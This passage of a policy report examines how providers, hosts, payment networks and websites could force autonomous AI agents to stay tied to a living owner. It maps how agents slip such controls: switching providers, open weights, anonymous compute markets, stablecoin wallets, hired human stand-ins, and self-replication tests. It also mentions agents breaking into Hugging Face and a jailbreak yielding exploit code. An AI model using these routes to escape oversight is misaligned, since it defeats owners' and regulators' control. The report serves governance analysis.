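An agent built on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, cannot act without the company that runs the model. At each step, the harness sends the provider the agent's instructions, a list of the tools it may use and the results of its last actions, and the provider returns the next action. If the provider stops replying, the harness keeps running but receives no actions to carry out.

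This traffic makes agents easier to recognise than they are on a website, where one can pass for a person with a browser. The provider can see the tool list, and an account that sends requests like these at four in the morning, every night for a month, is probably running an agent that nobody is watching. Providers could find unattended agents mostly from timestamps, and they already monitor some customers more closely than a tether would require. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps customers' data on its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller automated systems that screen exchanges for dangerous requests as they happen.

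Providers see accounts, though, and one account may stand for many agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, run by about 17,000 people, an average of nearly ninety agents each. An owner may pay attention to some of these agents and forget others that are still running. Other customers reach models through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, so the model company may know only the marketplace. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between providers so that none of them would see everything.

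### A renewal rule for long-running use

A provider could apply a tether only to accounts that run tools for weeks with nobody signed in, so that casual users are unaffected. It could ask the account holder every 30 days to confirm, with a fingerprint or security key, that the agent should continue. If nobody answers within another week, the provider would stop responding to the agent's requests.

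The failed travel firm's agent had enough prepaid credit to run for 150 days. If somebody at the firm had confirmed on the day it closed, this rule would have stopped the agent on day 37. The result would have been the same if the founder's credit card had still been charged, because a payment would not count as a confirmation.

The clock has to be tied to the customer, because anyone could reset a clock tied to a key (the secret code an agent uses to sign in) by creating a new key. A customer with ninety agents should also see them listed separately, with each one's spending and the date somebody last changed it. Otherwise, a single action by the customer would renew them all, including the forgotten ones. Because light users are exempt, an agent that spreads its work over several providers could look like a light user to each. Preventing this would require a token that all the providers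 check, like the one in the registry design.

A provider's motive to stop an agent depends on how the customer pays. If the agent runs on prepaid credit, the provider already has the money and saves computing by stopping it. If the provider charges a live card every month, stopping the agent ends that income and cuts off a customer who has never complained. Without a law or a scandal, few providers will do that voluntarily.

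### The identity checks providers make now

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask some customers to prove who they are. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require verification for certain products, features or models. A business supplies its legal name, address and official documents, and sometimes a tax or registration number. An individual photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that under the first version of the scheme, in April 2025, one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days.

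Anthropic introduced similar checks in April 2026, and TechRadar found some users already worried about where their documents would end up. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID images. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits the checks to "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine platform checks.

Limiting each person to one account would help a tethering scheme, because a hired stand-in could verify only one account, and someone whose account the company had closed could not register again with the same passport. But these checks record only who a customer was on the day. Neither company describes a regular renewal or asks whether the customer still wants an agent running. OpenAI also lets customers who fail verification keep the access they already have. An agent that someone set up on an older model and then abandoned may never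 trigger the check.

### How fast a hosted model can go

Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 showed how quickly a provider can cut off access. On 9 June, it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it announced the same day that it was cutting off everyone. By its own account, Fable 5 was then available to hundreds of millions of people.

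The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

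No registry or court could act that quickly against loose agents. The order was also crude, because Anthropic did not know enough about its customers. A company that cannot tell which users are foreign also cannot tell which agents are abandoned, so in an emergency it would have to stop supervised agents too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that AI companies should consider whether they need controls to assess users' nationality. Reliable records of who is responsible for each agent would let a provider act more narrowly. They would also let a government exclude people more precisely, which some customers will reasonably fear more than a stray agent.

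Cutting off a model may not stop the agents that use it. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a harness that could switch models could have continued with Opus 4.8 within minutes. To stop an agent, the provider has to cut off the customer's access to every model it sells, and even then the agent may switch to a competitor's model.

Another limit is that an order to one provider does not restrict other providers' models. The government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says its tests found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, and the government's letter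 gave no details to compare it with. The models Anthropic listed included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order addressed to Anthropic could not cover.

### Weights that nobody can call back

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order can have the effect that the June directive had. The developer can take down its own download page, but people who have already downloaded the files keep them. Hu and Rong write that within days of a release, other people produce variants, including compressed, merged and retrained versions and some with the safety training removed, which circulate through sites such as Hugging Face. They cite Casper and colleagues, who reviewed sixteen unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues concluded that none of the standard tools for closed models, such as input and output filters, usage policies and central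 monitoring, gives reliable assurance once the weights are public.

Companies will probably keep publishing models, because those that cannot match the leading laboratories' computing budgets compete by giving models away, which attracts developers to build on them.

Most people who use open weights, however, pay a hosting company to run them. The host sees the same traffic as a closed provider and can refuse the same agents. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. But any host can offer the same weights. An operator whose agent is refused by Fireworks can buy the identical model elsewhere, perhaps the same afternoon, whereas one whose agent is refused by Anthropic loses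 Claude. Checking for tethers would therefore do little to stop operators of untethered agents from using open models unless every significant host did it.

### What a refusing operator gives up

If all closed providers required a tether, an operator who refused would have to use the best open model. The operator would give up the difference in capability between the best closed and open models, which several groups have measured.

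*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figures for how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Anthropic had released Fable 5 177 days earlier, on 9 June. If Fable 5 set the score that Ergo matched, the government spent part of June holding back a level of ability that anyone could download by December.

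Other measures are in the same range. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, found in May that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, but its estimate agrees with Epoch's. The gap is wider for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the leading open model in October, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. A test of spatial reasoning with photographs of IKEA furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found a lag of about seven months.

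These are averages over tests, and how much the gap matters depends on the agent's job. An agent that posts insults can run on an older model. Cloutier and colleagues think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business, so an untethered agent could also do much ordinary paid work.

The gap matters most for agents that must earn money to keep running. If tethered agents on the newest closed models can finish a freelance job in half as many attempts as a self-funding agent on a model three months older, they can charge less. The self-funding agent then has to match their price while paying for its extra failures. The blogging agent described earlier has a small weekly surplus, so it could not afford to lose much income to better-equipped rivals. An art project with a year's computing paid in advance has no competitors, so the gap would barely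 affect it.

### The hardware for a strong open model

The measured gap assumes that the operator can run the best open model, but few people own a machine that can. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to serve the model, and Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more processors. Mozilla calls such a model open but not runnable by most who hold it. The 27-billion-parameter model that Hu and Rong imagine on a Mac Mini would take up around 14 gigabytes with each parameter compressed to four bits, less than a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3.

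Smaller machines run weaker models. Mozilla used data from the start of September to compare the models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| Where the model runs | Loss of ability | Who can refuse the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A closed provider's machines | None | The provider |
| A hosting company with the best open model | 3 points behind the closed leader | The host, though others offer the same weights |
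| One server | 10 points below the top | The server's owner, if the operator rents it |
| One graphics chip (GPU) | 23 points below the top | Nobody, if the operator owns the machine |

Epoch AI describes an 8-point gap on its own index as similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. That index uses a different scale, but a 23-point drop is plainly much worse than a delay of three or four months. An operator who wants to be beyond anyone's reach therefore loses capability twice, first by using open weights and again by using a small model. An operator who won't accept the second loss has to rent computing power, and so depends on a host again.

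An enforcement chokepoint that depends on model size is temporary, because operators will lose less by running agents on their own hardware as small models improve. In two years, a 27-billion-parameter model may match one that now needs a rack of chips.

### What hosts must know about their customers

A company that rents out computers sees less of an agent than a model provider does. It knows the customer's account and payment details, processor use and how much data goes in and out, but it doesn't normally look inside the customer's programs. An agent that calls a model elsewhere is just a small script on a cheap server, and to the host it looks much like an ordinary website. Because the host would struggle to identify agents, it would have to tie every rented machine to a person, whatever the machine runs.

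American export rules long went unapplied to renting out computing capacity. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that the rules did not cover it because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, while demand in China plummeted, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Customers who lose one source of computing move to another that is still available, and there is no reason to think the operators of untethered agents would behave differently.

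BIS published a rule against this on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS is accepting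 comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

The rule does have two features that a tether would need. It covers access through an intermediary, and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to find out who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. It also applies when a chip's use changes after delivery, so checking once at the time of sale is no longer enough.

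But it will hardly ever affect an ownerless agent. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and precision. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 760 of them. Eight chips serving Kimi K3 would come to about 4 per cent of the threshold even if each scored four times as much as an H100. The rule also depends on where the customer's company has its headquarters, whereas a tether requires a living person who is still paying attention. A hobbyist in Ohio could rent one server and forget about it without anyone breaking the rule.

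WilmerHale doubts whether BIS had the authority to regulate computing as a service, noting that the bureau had pressed Congress for a law granting it. A tethering rule for hosts would face the same doubt if it relied on the same powers.

### Markets with no one at the desk

Some computing markets have no company that could check buyers. Hu and Rong describe Akash and io.net, where anyone can offer processing power, anyone can buy it, and software matches the two without a contract between them. Buyers have to pay, often in cryptocurrency, but according to Hu and Rong, nobody has to establish who they are.

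Phala and Marlin go further by running the work inside secure hardware enclaves that sellers of computing power cannot see into, so sellers could not recognise an ownerless agent even if they wanted to. They could only check the buyers, whom they never meet.

Hu and Rong argue that such markets matter even if few agents use them, because an agent on an ordinary cloud can move there when a regulator applies pressure. But the travel firm's abandoned agent would stay where it is, because it has nobody to move it and was never given the ability to relocate. These markets mainly weaken checks on operators who refused a tether and are still around to move their agents, and on agents that can move themselves.

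The people who supply the machines also live in some country, whose government could require them to ask for tethers. The government would have to find and persuade many small sellers, whereas a rule for large cloud companies would mean contacting only a few. It is unclear whether a buyer could assemble enough matching chips from small sellers to run a model the size of Kimi K3. If the market could supply only single chips, the operator would have to use a weaker model, as on a machine at home.

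### Agents that buy their own computing

Checks on hosts assume that a person signs up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has studied whether an agent could do so itself. Its RepliBench tests, released in April 2025, divided self-replication into tasks: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights, installing them on a new machine and keeping the copy running. The best models of the time did well on many of these tasks and could start machines with cloud companies. Their main obstacles included identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

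That finding is out of date. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that the best models had a success rate of about 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. The tests included simplified versions of the identity checks an agent would face when it tried to pay for computing. These were controlled exercises, however, and the institute judged that the models it tested could not complete a long chain of such steps unnoticed, as a real agent would have to. Models have improved considerably since, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do.

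An identity check at sign-up becomes less useful to a host each year. An agent that passes once with a borrowed or invented identity keeps the account for as long as it pays. The host would do better to repeat the check at intervals, on a physical device the agent cannot operate, and to hold the named person responsible for what the agent does. A person paid to stand in for the agent could still pass, but would have to keep returning for checks and would be named on the account when complaints came.

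### Many lawful users, few refusers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against broad identity checks in *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*. It compares them with the US law that makes banks report every cash transaction over $10,000. By Cato's figures, that law cost $59 billion to comply with in a single year and produced 28 million reports, from which the tax authority opened 275 investigations, or about one per 100,000 reports. This ratio may understate the system's value because it leaves out other agencies' cases and any crime the reports deterred, but Congress has repeatedly tried to cut the number of reports.

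Cato also expects honest firms to describe their work in full, while others would spread it over several accounts and providers or run open-weight models on their own hardware, so that a check would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". The records would be stored in one place, where a thief could learn which companies were testing which systems. Researchers who knew that someone was recording their questions might stop asking them.

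Enforcement mistakes also affect lawful users. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge said he had sent a screen capture of his ID instead of a photograph. OpenAI rejected it and told him that verification was no longer available to his organisation. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reports complaints from holders of Russian passports that Anthropic blocked them after they had verified themselves, although some lived in countries where Claude is available. These are users' own reports, and nobody has established how many people were affected or why.

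In an example with invented figures, a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom intend to run an agent without a tether. If 2 per cent of lawful customers fail an identity check because of bad photographs and similar accidents, checking everyone locks out about 20,000 lawful customers. Checking only the 3 per cent of customers whose agents run unattended for more than a month locks out about 600. Under either policy, the 100 can leave for a host that doesn't check identity.

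A tether's expiry requirement is less intrusive than its identity requirement. A provider can ask an account holder to confirm every month that an agent should continue without learning the holder's name. This confirmation alone would have stopped the travel firm's agent on the same day as a rule that also required a passport. Cato objects mostly to collecting identities and records of what people do, and a bare confirmation collects neither. Since abandoned agents are the ones a tether can reliably stop, a provider could get much of the benefit from monthly confirmation and keep identity checks for cases where somebody may later need to find the owner.

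Cato accepts such identity checks when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. The checks work then because people who refuse them cannot yet get the newest abilities elsewhere. That changes once open weights catch up, which takes about three months for the best model by Raschka's count, and six or seven for hacking. If a provider keeps checking passports for the same abilities after that, it checks only its lawful customers, because those who refuse have already left.

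## Enforcement by payment networks

An operator who leaves a host that checks passports still has to pay the next host, so banks and card networks are an obvious place to require a tether. Banks have some advantages over hosts because they already know who their customers are and can freeze an account within minutes. They also have their own reason to refuse unauthorised payments, since the bank or the merchant may bear the loss when a cardholder disputes a charge.

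### The owner's card

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with its owner's card. The owner gives the agent the card number, or leaves it signed in to a shop that has the card on file. The bank checked the owner's identity when it opened the account, and it can block the card or reverse a disputed purchase.

An abandoned agent can keep paying this way until the card expires, as the failed travel firm's agent could when the founder had used her own card. Expiry may not stop it either, because card networks run services that give merchants a replacement card's details so that subscriptions don't lapse.

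Someone who releases an agent on purpose has less use for a payment card. Qu and colleagues point out that agents have no identity as natural persons, so they have great difficulty accessing ordinary banking. The builder could lend the agent a card, but the bank would know the builder's name and could cut the agent off.

A bank that wanted to refuse payments from untethered agents wouldn't know which ones to refuse, because a payment from a forgotten agent looks much like one from an owner who buys the same thing every month.

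### Proof that the owner agreed

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to show that an agent is paying and that its owner agreed. The agent presents a mandate, a permission signed by its owner. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker, because the designers think nobody can reliably stop outsiders from slipping instructions into what an agent reads. The wallet company, the merchant and the payment processor therefore do the checking with ordinary code outside the agent's control.

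In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless sign-in (Nawrocki, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, 2026). The Alliance is also working from Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard announced in March (Shopifreaks, *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance*, 2026). According to Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 sets out how the companies involved pass on the owner's consent, while Verifiable Intent gives banks, networks and merchants evidence of that consent that they can check themselves. It does this by linking the owner to a cryptographic key, often one the owner unlocks on a phone or similar device. Visa had connected its own agent payments to ChatGPT by June, according to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol blog.

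Enforcement by payment networks is at an early stage. Lumar's *AP2*, a page of vendor documentation last checked on 28 July 2026, rates adoption as "early pilots" with a flat trend. The protocol's sample programs only simulate payment companies.

### One purchase, from permission to receipt

The documentation includes a worked example in which an agent buys a pair of limited-edition gold trainers for $199 while the owner is away.

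Suppose the owner sets the task at 10:00. The agent drafts two permissions. One covers what it may buy and from which shop, and the other sets a spending limit of $200. A screen that contains no AI, such as a page in the owner's wallet app, shows her both. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the app signs them. The permissions expire at 11:00. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without that key.

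After the owner leaves, the agent finds the shoes. The shop sends back a signed order for $199, and the agent signs a payment for exactly that order. The agent sends the signed payment and the owner's spending permission to the company that holds her card details. That company checks the signatures and the limits, then issues a payment token that works only for this purchase. The agent gives the shop the token and the permission to buy. The shop checks that the order matches what the owner allowed and asks its payment processor for the money. The processor checks the token again, and everyone gets a signed receipt.

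If the owner died at 10:30, the agent could still buy the shoes until its permission expired at 11:00. After that, the card company and the shop should refuse the purchase, and nobody would be left to sign a new permission. For a single purchase, AP2's expiry already does most of what a tether would do.

But the expiry is optional. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends setting it to the shortest time that allows the agent to finish its task. An owner may sign a permission that the agent can use repeatedly, and one example in the documentation allows a payment every month, up to 12 times. If each payment is $200 and the owner dies the day after the first, the agent can make 11 more, spending $2,200. A total budget of $1,000 would allow only four of those 11. The payment limit and the budget are also optional, so an owner could omit all three and sign a monthly permission that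 never runs out.

The protocol describes no way to revoke a permission. It recommends that the shopping agent let users manage the permissions still in force, but this is little help once the agent has no user. The bank can still cancel the card if someone asks it to.

The company that holds the card details would be best placed to enforce a tether, since the agent needs a token from it for every purchase. AP2 lets anyone define new conditions for a permission, so the wallet app could add one requiring the agent's registration to be current. Before issuing a token, the company would check with the registry that the owner had confirmed that day, and refuse if she hadn't. With daily confirmation, this would stop all 11 payments in the example.

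A card company that didn't recognise the condition would also refuse, because AP2 requires companies to reject any permission with a condition they don't recognise. The refusal can prompt the agent to bring the owner back to approve the purchase in person, which an owner who was only on holiday could do. The token would need to expire no later than the permission, or an agent could collect a token just before the permission expired and use it afterwards.

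None of this identifies the agent, a task AP2 leaves to other protocols. Nor does it prevent an agent from typing a stored card number into an ordinary web form. To stop this, card networks would have to make banks challenge payments that look automated, and banks would then ask lawful customers to confirm more of their own purchases.

### Paying without an account

x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed, allows software to pay without any bank. Payments are usually in stablecoins, digital tokens that a company issues and promises to keep at a fixed value, typically one dollar. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes the exchange. An agent asks a server for something, such as a data file. The server replies with "402 Payment Required", a code that web standards had long reserved, and states the price. The agent signs a stablecoin payment from its wallet and repeats the request.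 A service called a facilitator verifies the payment for the seller, and the server sends the file.

No step in an x402 payment identifies the payer. The signature proves only that the payer holds the wallet's key, so anyone who steals the key can spend the money. In October 2025, 402bridge, a service associated with x402, lost over 17,000 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) that way, according to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*. An abandoned agent can keep using x402 until its wallet is empty, and a deliberately released agent can use it from its first day.

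The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced on 14 July that the body in charge of x402 was operational. The body has 40 members, including every major card network, according to LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The payments company Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm created a rival to x402, the Machine Payments Protocol, with backing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa.

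It is unclear how much agents use x402. LCX reports about 75 million transactions in 30 days, worth $24 million, or an average of 32 cents each. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news service, put the number at around 54,900 a day in the spring, which would be about 1.6 million a month. BIIA says much of the early volume came from speculation in a meme coin. Even the larger total is tiny for a payment network, but $24 million a month would pay for roughly 33,000 agents at the $168 a week that the blogging agent would cost.

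The facilitator is well placed to check for tethers because it can verify payments for many sellers. It could require the registry's token before approving a payment. But sellers choose their facilitator and might prefer one that turns away fewer customers. Sellers who want proof of consent can already combine x402 with AP2, which includes an example of an agent paying through x402 with its owner's signed permission.

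| How the agent pays | Identity check | Who can freeze the money | Can anyone reverse a payment? | Use by an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's card | The bank checked the owner | The bank | Often, after a dispute | Until the card stops working |
| Card with AP2 | The same, plus the owner's signed consent | The bank | Often, with the permissions as evidence | Until the permission expires or runs out |
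| x402 with a stablecoin | None | The stablecoin's issuer | Only if the seller sends a refund | While the wallet has money |
| Cryptocurrency with no issuer, such as ether | None | Nobody | Only if the seller sends a refund | While sellers accept it |

### Transaction limits, freezes and trained refusals

Hadfield and colleagues worry about a different danger, that agents could build up wealth faster than regulators can react, whether on a malicious person's orders or of their own accord. They argue that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents pay and do nothing about this accumulation. They suggest making agents pass compliance checks before they can transact, limiting the kinds of transaction they may make, and agreeing procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

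Transaction caps would do little to stop abandoned agents. The travel firm's agent cost $4 a day and the blogging agent would cost $24, so any cap low enough to stop them would also stop most useful agents. A cap limits how much harm an agent can do in a day, but the agent can keep doing that much harm indefinitely.

Account freezes are more promising, though someone first has to find out that an account belongs to a rogue agent. A tether could alert the bank when an agent loses its owner. If the owner's confirmation lapsed, the registry would notify the bank, which would suspend the agent's payments. The bank should still allow other payments from the account, so that an owner who misses a confirmation while in hospital doesn't also miss a rent payment.

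Hadfield and colleagues also suggest that AI companies train models to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to. They think this would be an easier first step than extending identity checks to the whole economy, which would be onerous and hard to apply evenly. This training could work well against an agent that turns to cryptocurrency by itself after a bank closes its account. It wouldn't stop the artist who releases an agent with a wallet, because she has given the explicit instruction. The owner of a blockchain agent has also given that instruction, and it still stands after the owner's death. If a model's weights are open, someone could retrain it to remove the refusal.

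They themselves worry that strict rules could drive agents towards cryptocurrency. An agent shut out of banking could earn money in the informal economy and store it in hidden wallets, and nobody could reverse its payments.

The people most likely to switch from cards to cryptocurrency because of strict card rules are lawful owners who find the checks tiresome. An abandoned agent is unlikely to switch by itself unless its owner set up a wallet or it is capable enough to open one. Builders who want their agents to have no owner would probably choose cryptocurrency anyway. If enough lawful owners switch, more shops will accept stablecoins, and ownerless agents will have more places to spend money. This is a good argument for keeping the checks light. Confirming once a month that an agent should continue gives an honest owner little reason to leave the card system, but requiring a compliance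 review before every new type of purchase might drive that owner away.

### Tornado Cash under sanctions

The sanctions on Tornado Cash, a money-mixing service, are the closest thing to a real test of payment restrictions on software that nobody can switch off. The US Treasury imposed them in August 2022, barring Americans from using the service, and said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. The program kept running, even after a court jailed its co-founder.

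Use of the program fell sharply at first. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that the money flowing in dropped by 68 per cent in the 30 days after the sanctions. Companies around the program caused much of the drop. Its website went down, and firms that connect ordinary users to the Ethereum network blocked requests to it. People with the skill to reach the program directly could still use it, and some did.

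In November 2024 a US federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by imposing the sanctions. The law allowed it to block property, and a program that nobody can change is not property because nobody can own or control it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August a New York jury convicted another co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. American authorities could therefore still prosecute the people behind the service after losing their means of restricting the service itself. With an ownerless agent, they would need a way to restrict the agent itself, since there may be nobody to prosecute.

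The same loss of business would hurt an agent much more than it hurt Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash has no bills of its own because its users pay the network's fees, so it can survive any fall in traffic. If the blogging agent's income fell by 68 per cent, from $200 to $64 a week, the agent would be $104 a week short of its costs and would stop when its savings ran out. An agent with a large endowment could keep running for years, but it would still need sellers willing to take its money.

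### Freezing stablecoins

Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the blockchain. However, the issuer of a stablecoin may be able to freeze tokens held in the wallet. Circle, which issues USDC, keeps a list of blocked addresses in the program that runs the currency, and any transfer to or from a listed address fails. Soon after the 2022 sanctions, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC held at Tornado Cash addresses. The company Tether (unrelated to the tethers in this report) can also freeze its own dollar stablecoin. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical ability to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens.

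This gives the dead owner's family, in Hu and Fangting's example, someone to serve their court order on. They can't reach the agent or its sealed keys, but if it holds its savings in USDC, they could ask a court to order Circle to freeze the wallet. The freeze would stop the agent from spending the money but wouldn't return it to the family. If the owner had registered the wallet's address before she died, the registry could request the freeze as soon as her confirmations stopped. A freeze is one of the few measures against an agent with sealed keys that would work without the agent's cooperation. However, Circle would have to accept such requests, and it has no obvious commercial reason to freeze customers' money because a confirmation is overdue.

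A freeze also requires knowing which wallet the agent uses. An unregistered agent doesn't disclose its address, and if it copies itself, each copy may have its own wallet. An agent that expects a freeze can exchange its stablecoins for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. If the blogging agent kept one week's costs in USDC and everything else in ether, a freeze would lock up at most $168. The agent would then be exposed to changes in ether's price and would have to convert a little each week. An abandoned agent whose owner never planned for a freeze would probably not have this arrangement.

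Issuers could go further and let only registered wallets hold their tokens. That would catch unregistered agents, but it would also require everyone with a stablecoin wallet to register, and many would move to currencies without an issuer.

### What the money has to buy

To keep running, an agent has to spend what it earns on models, computing or people's work. Some model services and hosts already accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can buy from them without opening a bank account.

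Sellers of computing power usually need a bank account. A company that rents out computers pays for electricity, rent and wages in ordinary currency, so it sells the cryptocurrency it receives through an exchange, which in most large economies must verify its customers' identities. Banks and exchanges could make tether checks a condition of serving such sellers, just as the firms around Tornado Cash cut it off from most ordinary users. A large seller with thousands of lawful customers would probably comply, since losing its bank account would cost far more than losing a few agents. But a person who rents out one graphics card could spend the cryptocurrency directly, or convert so little that nobody asks where it came from.

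People who work for agents are even harder to supervise. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. An agent that cannot rent a server could pay someone $100 in cryptocurrency to rent one in their own name. The host would have a real customer with a valid passport and a working card, and no bank could see the agent's payment to that person. Repeated identity checks by the host would at least raise the price people charge for doing this.

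Payment controls also don't stop agents that take what they need without paying. ITWeb points out that the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing. They ran on machines that other people paid for, including a customer's test environment on another platform, which they used to get into Hugging Face.

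## Enforcement by websites

Even an agent that never pays for anything needs websites to post, book, sign up and send messages. Each site can decide whom to serve, so it could ask for a tether when an agent tries to act. The main difficulty is recognising agents, because people and programs use the same pages.

### How a site tells visitors apart

The oldest method is a text file called robots.txt, in which a site lists the parts that automated visitors should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Site owners wrote these files with crawlers in mind, the programs that copy pages for search engines, and it is debatable whether an agent that opens one page at its user's request counts as a crawler.

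Browsers also send a user-agent string with each request, a line of text that names the software. Any program can send any string, and even strings sent in good faith can be confusing. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post by a former Mozilla employee on the blog Educated Guesswork, points out that Chrome's string also contains the names of rival browsers. Sites have long withheld features from browsers they don't recognise, so makers of new browsers often copy a popular string. A misleading string is therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

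Sites can also look at how fast a visitor moves between pages and what kind of network the requests come from. These signals give only a probability that the visitor is an agent. They work worst when the agent runs inside its user's own browser, with the user's saved passwords and cookies (the small files that keep people logged in). Educated Guesswork describes an agent that shares all of this as "basically the user".

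### What a signature proves

Signed requests would let an honest agent identify itself in a way that others can't copy. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a standard for them. Its September draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), replaced *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, which Meunier and Major (2026) had submitted as individuals. The standard is still a draft, but it has a working group behind it, which Aylward's AIGA never had.

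Suppose the travel firm signs its agent's requests. It creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key on the agent's server and publishes the public key in a directory on its web domain. Each request to an airline carries a signature and a Signature-Agent header with the directory's address. The airline fetches the public key and checks the signature against it. If they match, the request came from somebody who holds the firm's private key.

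A signature that matches the firm's published key doesn't show that anyone at the firm still wants the agent to run. The failed firm had paid for its server and domain well in advance, so its key directory could stay online and its signatures could remain valid for months after the last employee left. A stranger who later bought the domain could publish new keys there and sign requests as the firm. If an AI company signs for all its customers' agents, the signature identifies the company, not the customer.

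A companion draft submitted to the IETF would let signers publish a "Signature Agent Card" stating who they are, what their agent is for and how many requests to expect. Signers write their own cards, so a card's reliability depends on the signer.

A signature could support a tether if the registry hosted the key directory and listed the agent's key only while the owner's daily confirmation was current. Airlines would have to fetch the directory often, because an airline that kept a copy of the key for a week would keep admitting an abandoned agent for that long.

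A missing signature currently proves almost nothing, because an unsigned request may come from a person, from a lawful agent whose developer hasn't adopted the draft, or from an agent whose operator is hiding. People planning the standard also wanted to avoid creating new choke points around the identity of software other than browsers. A rule that admitted only signed agents would conflict with that aim.

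### Counting bots

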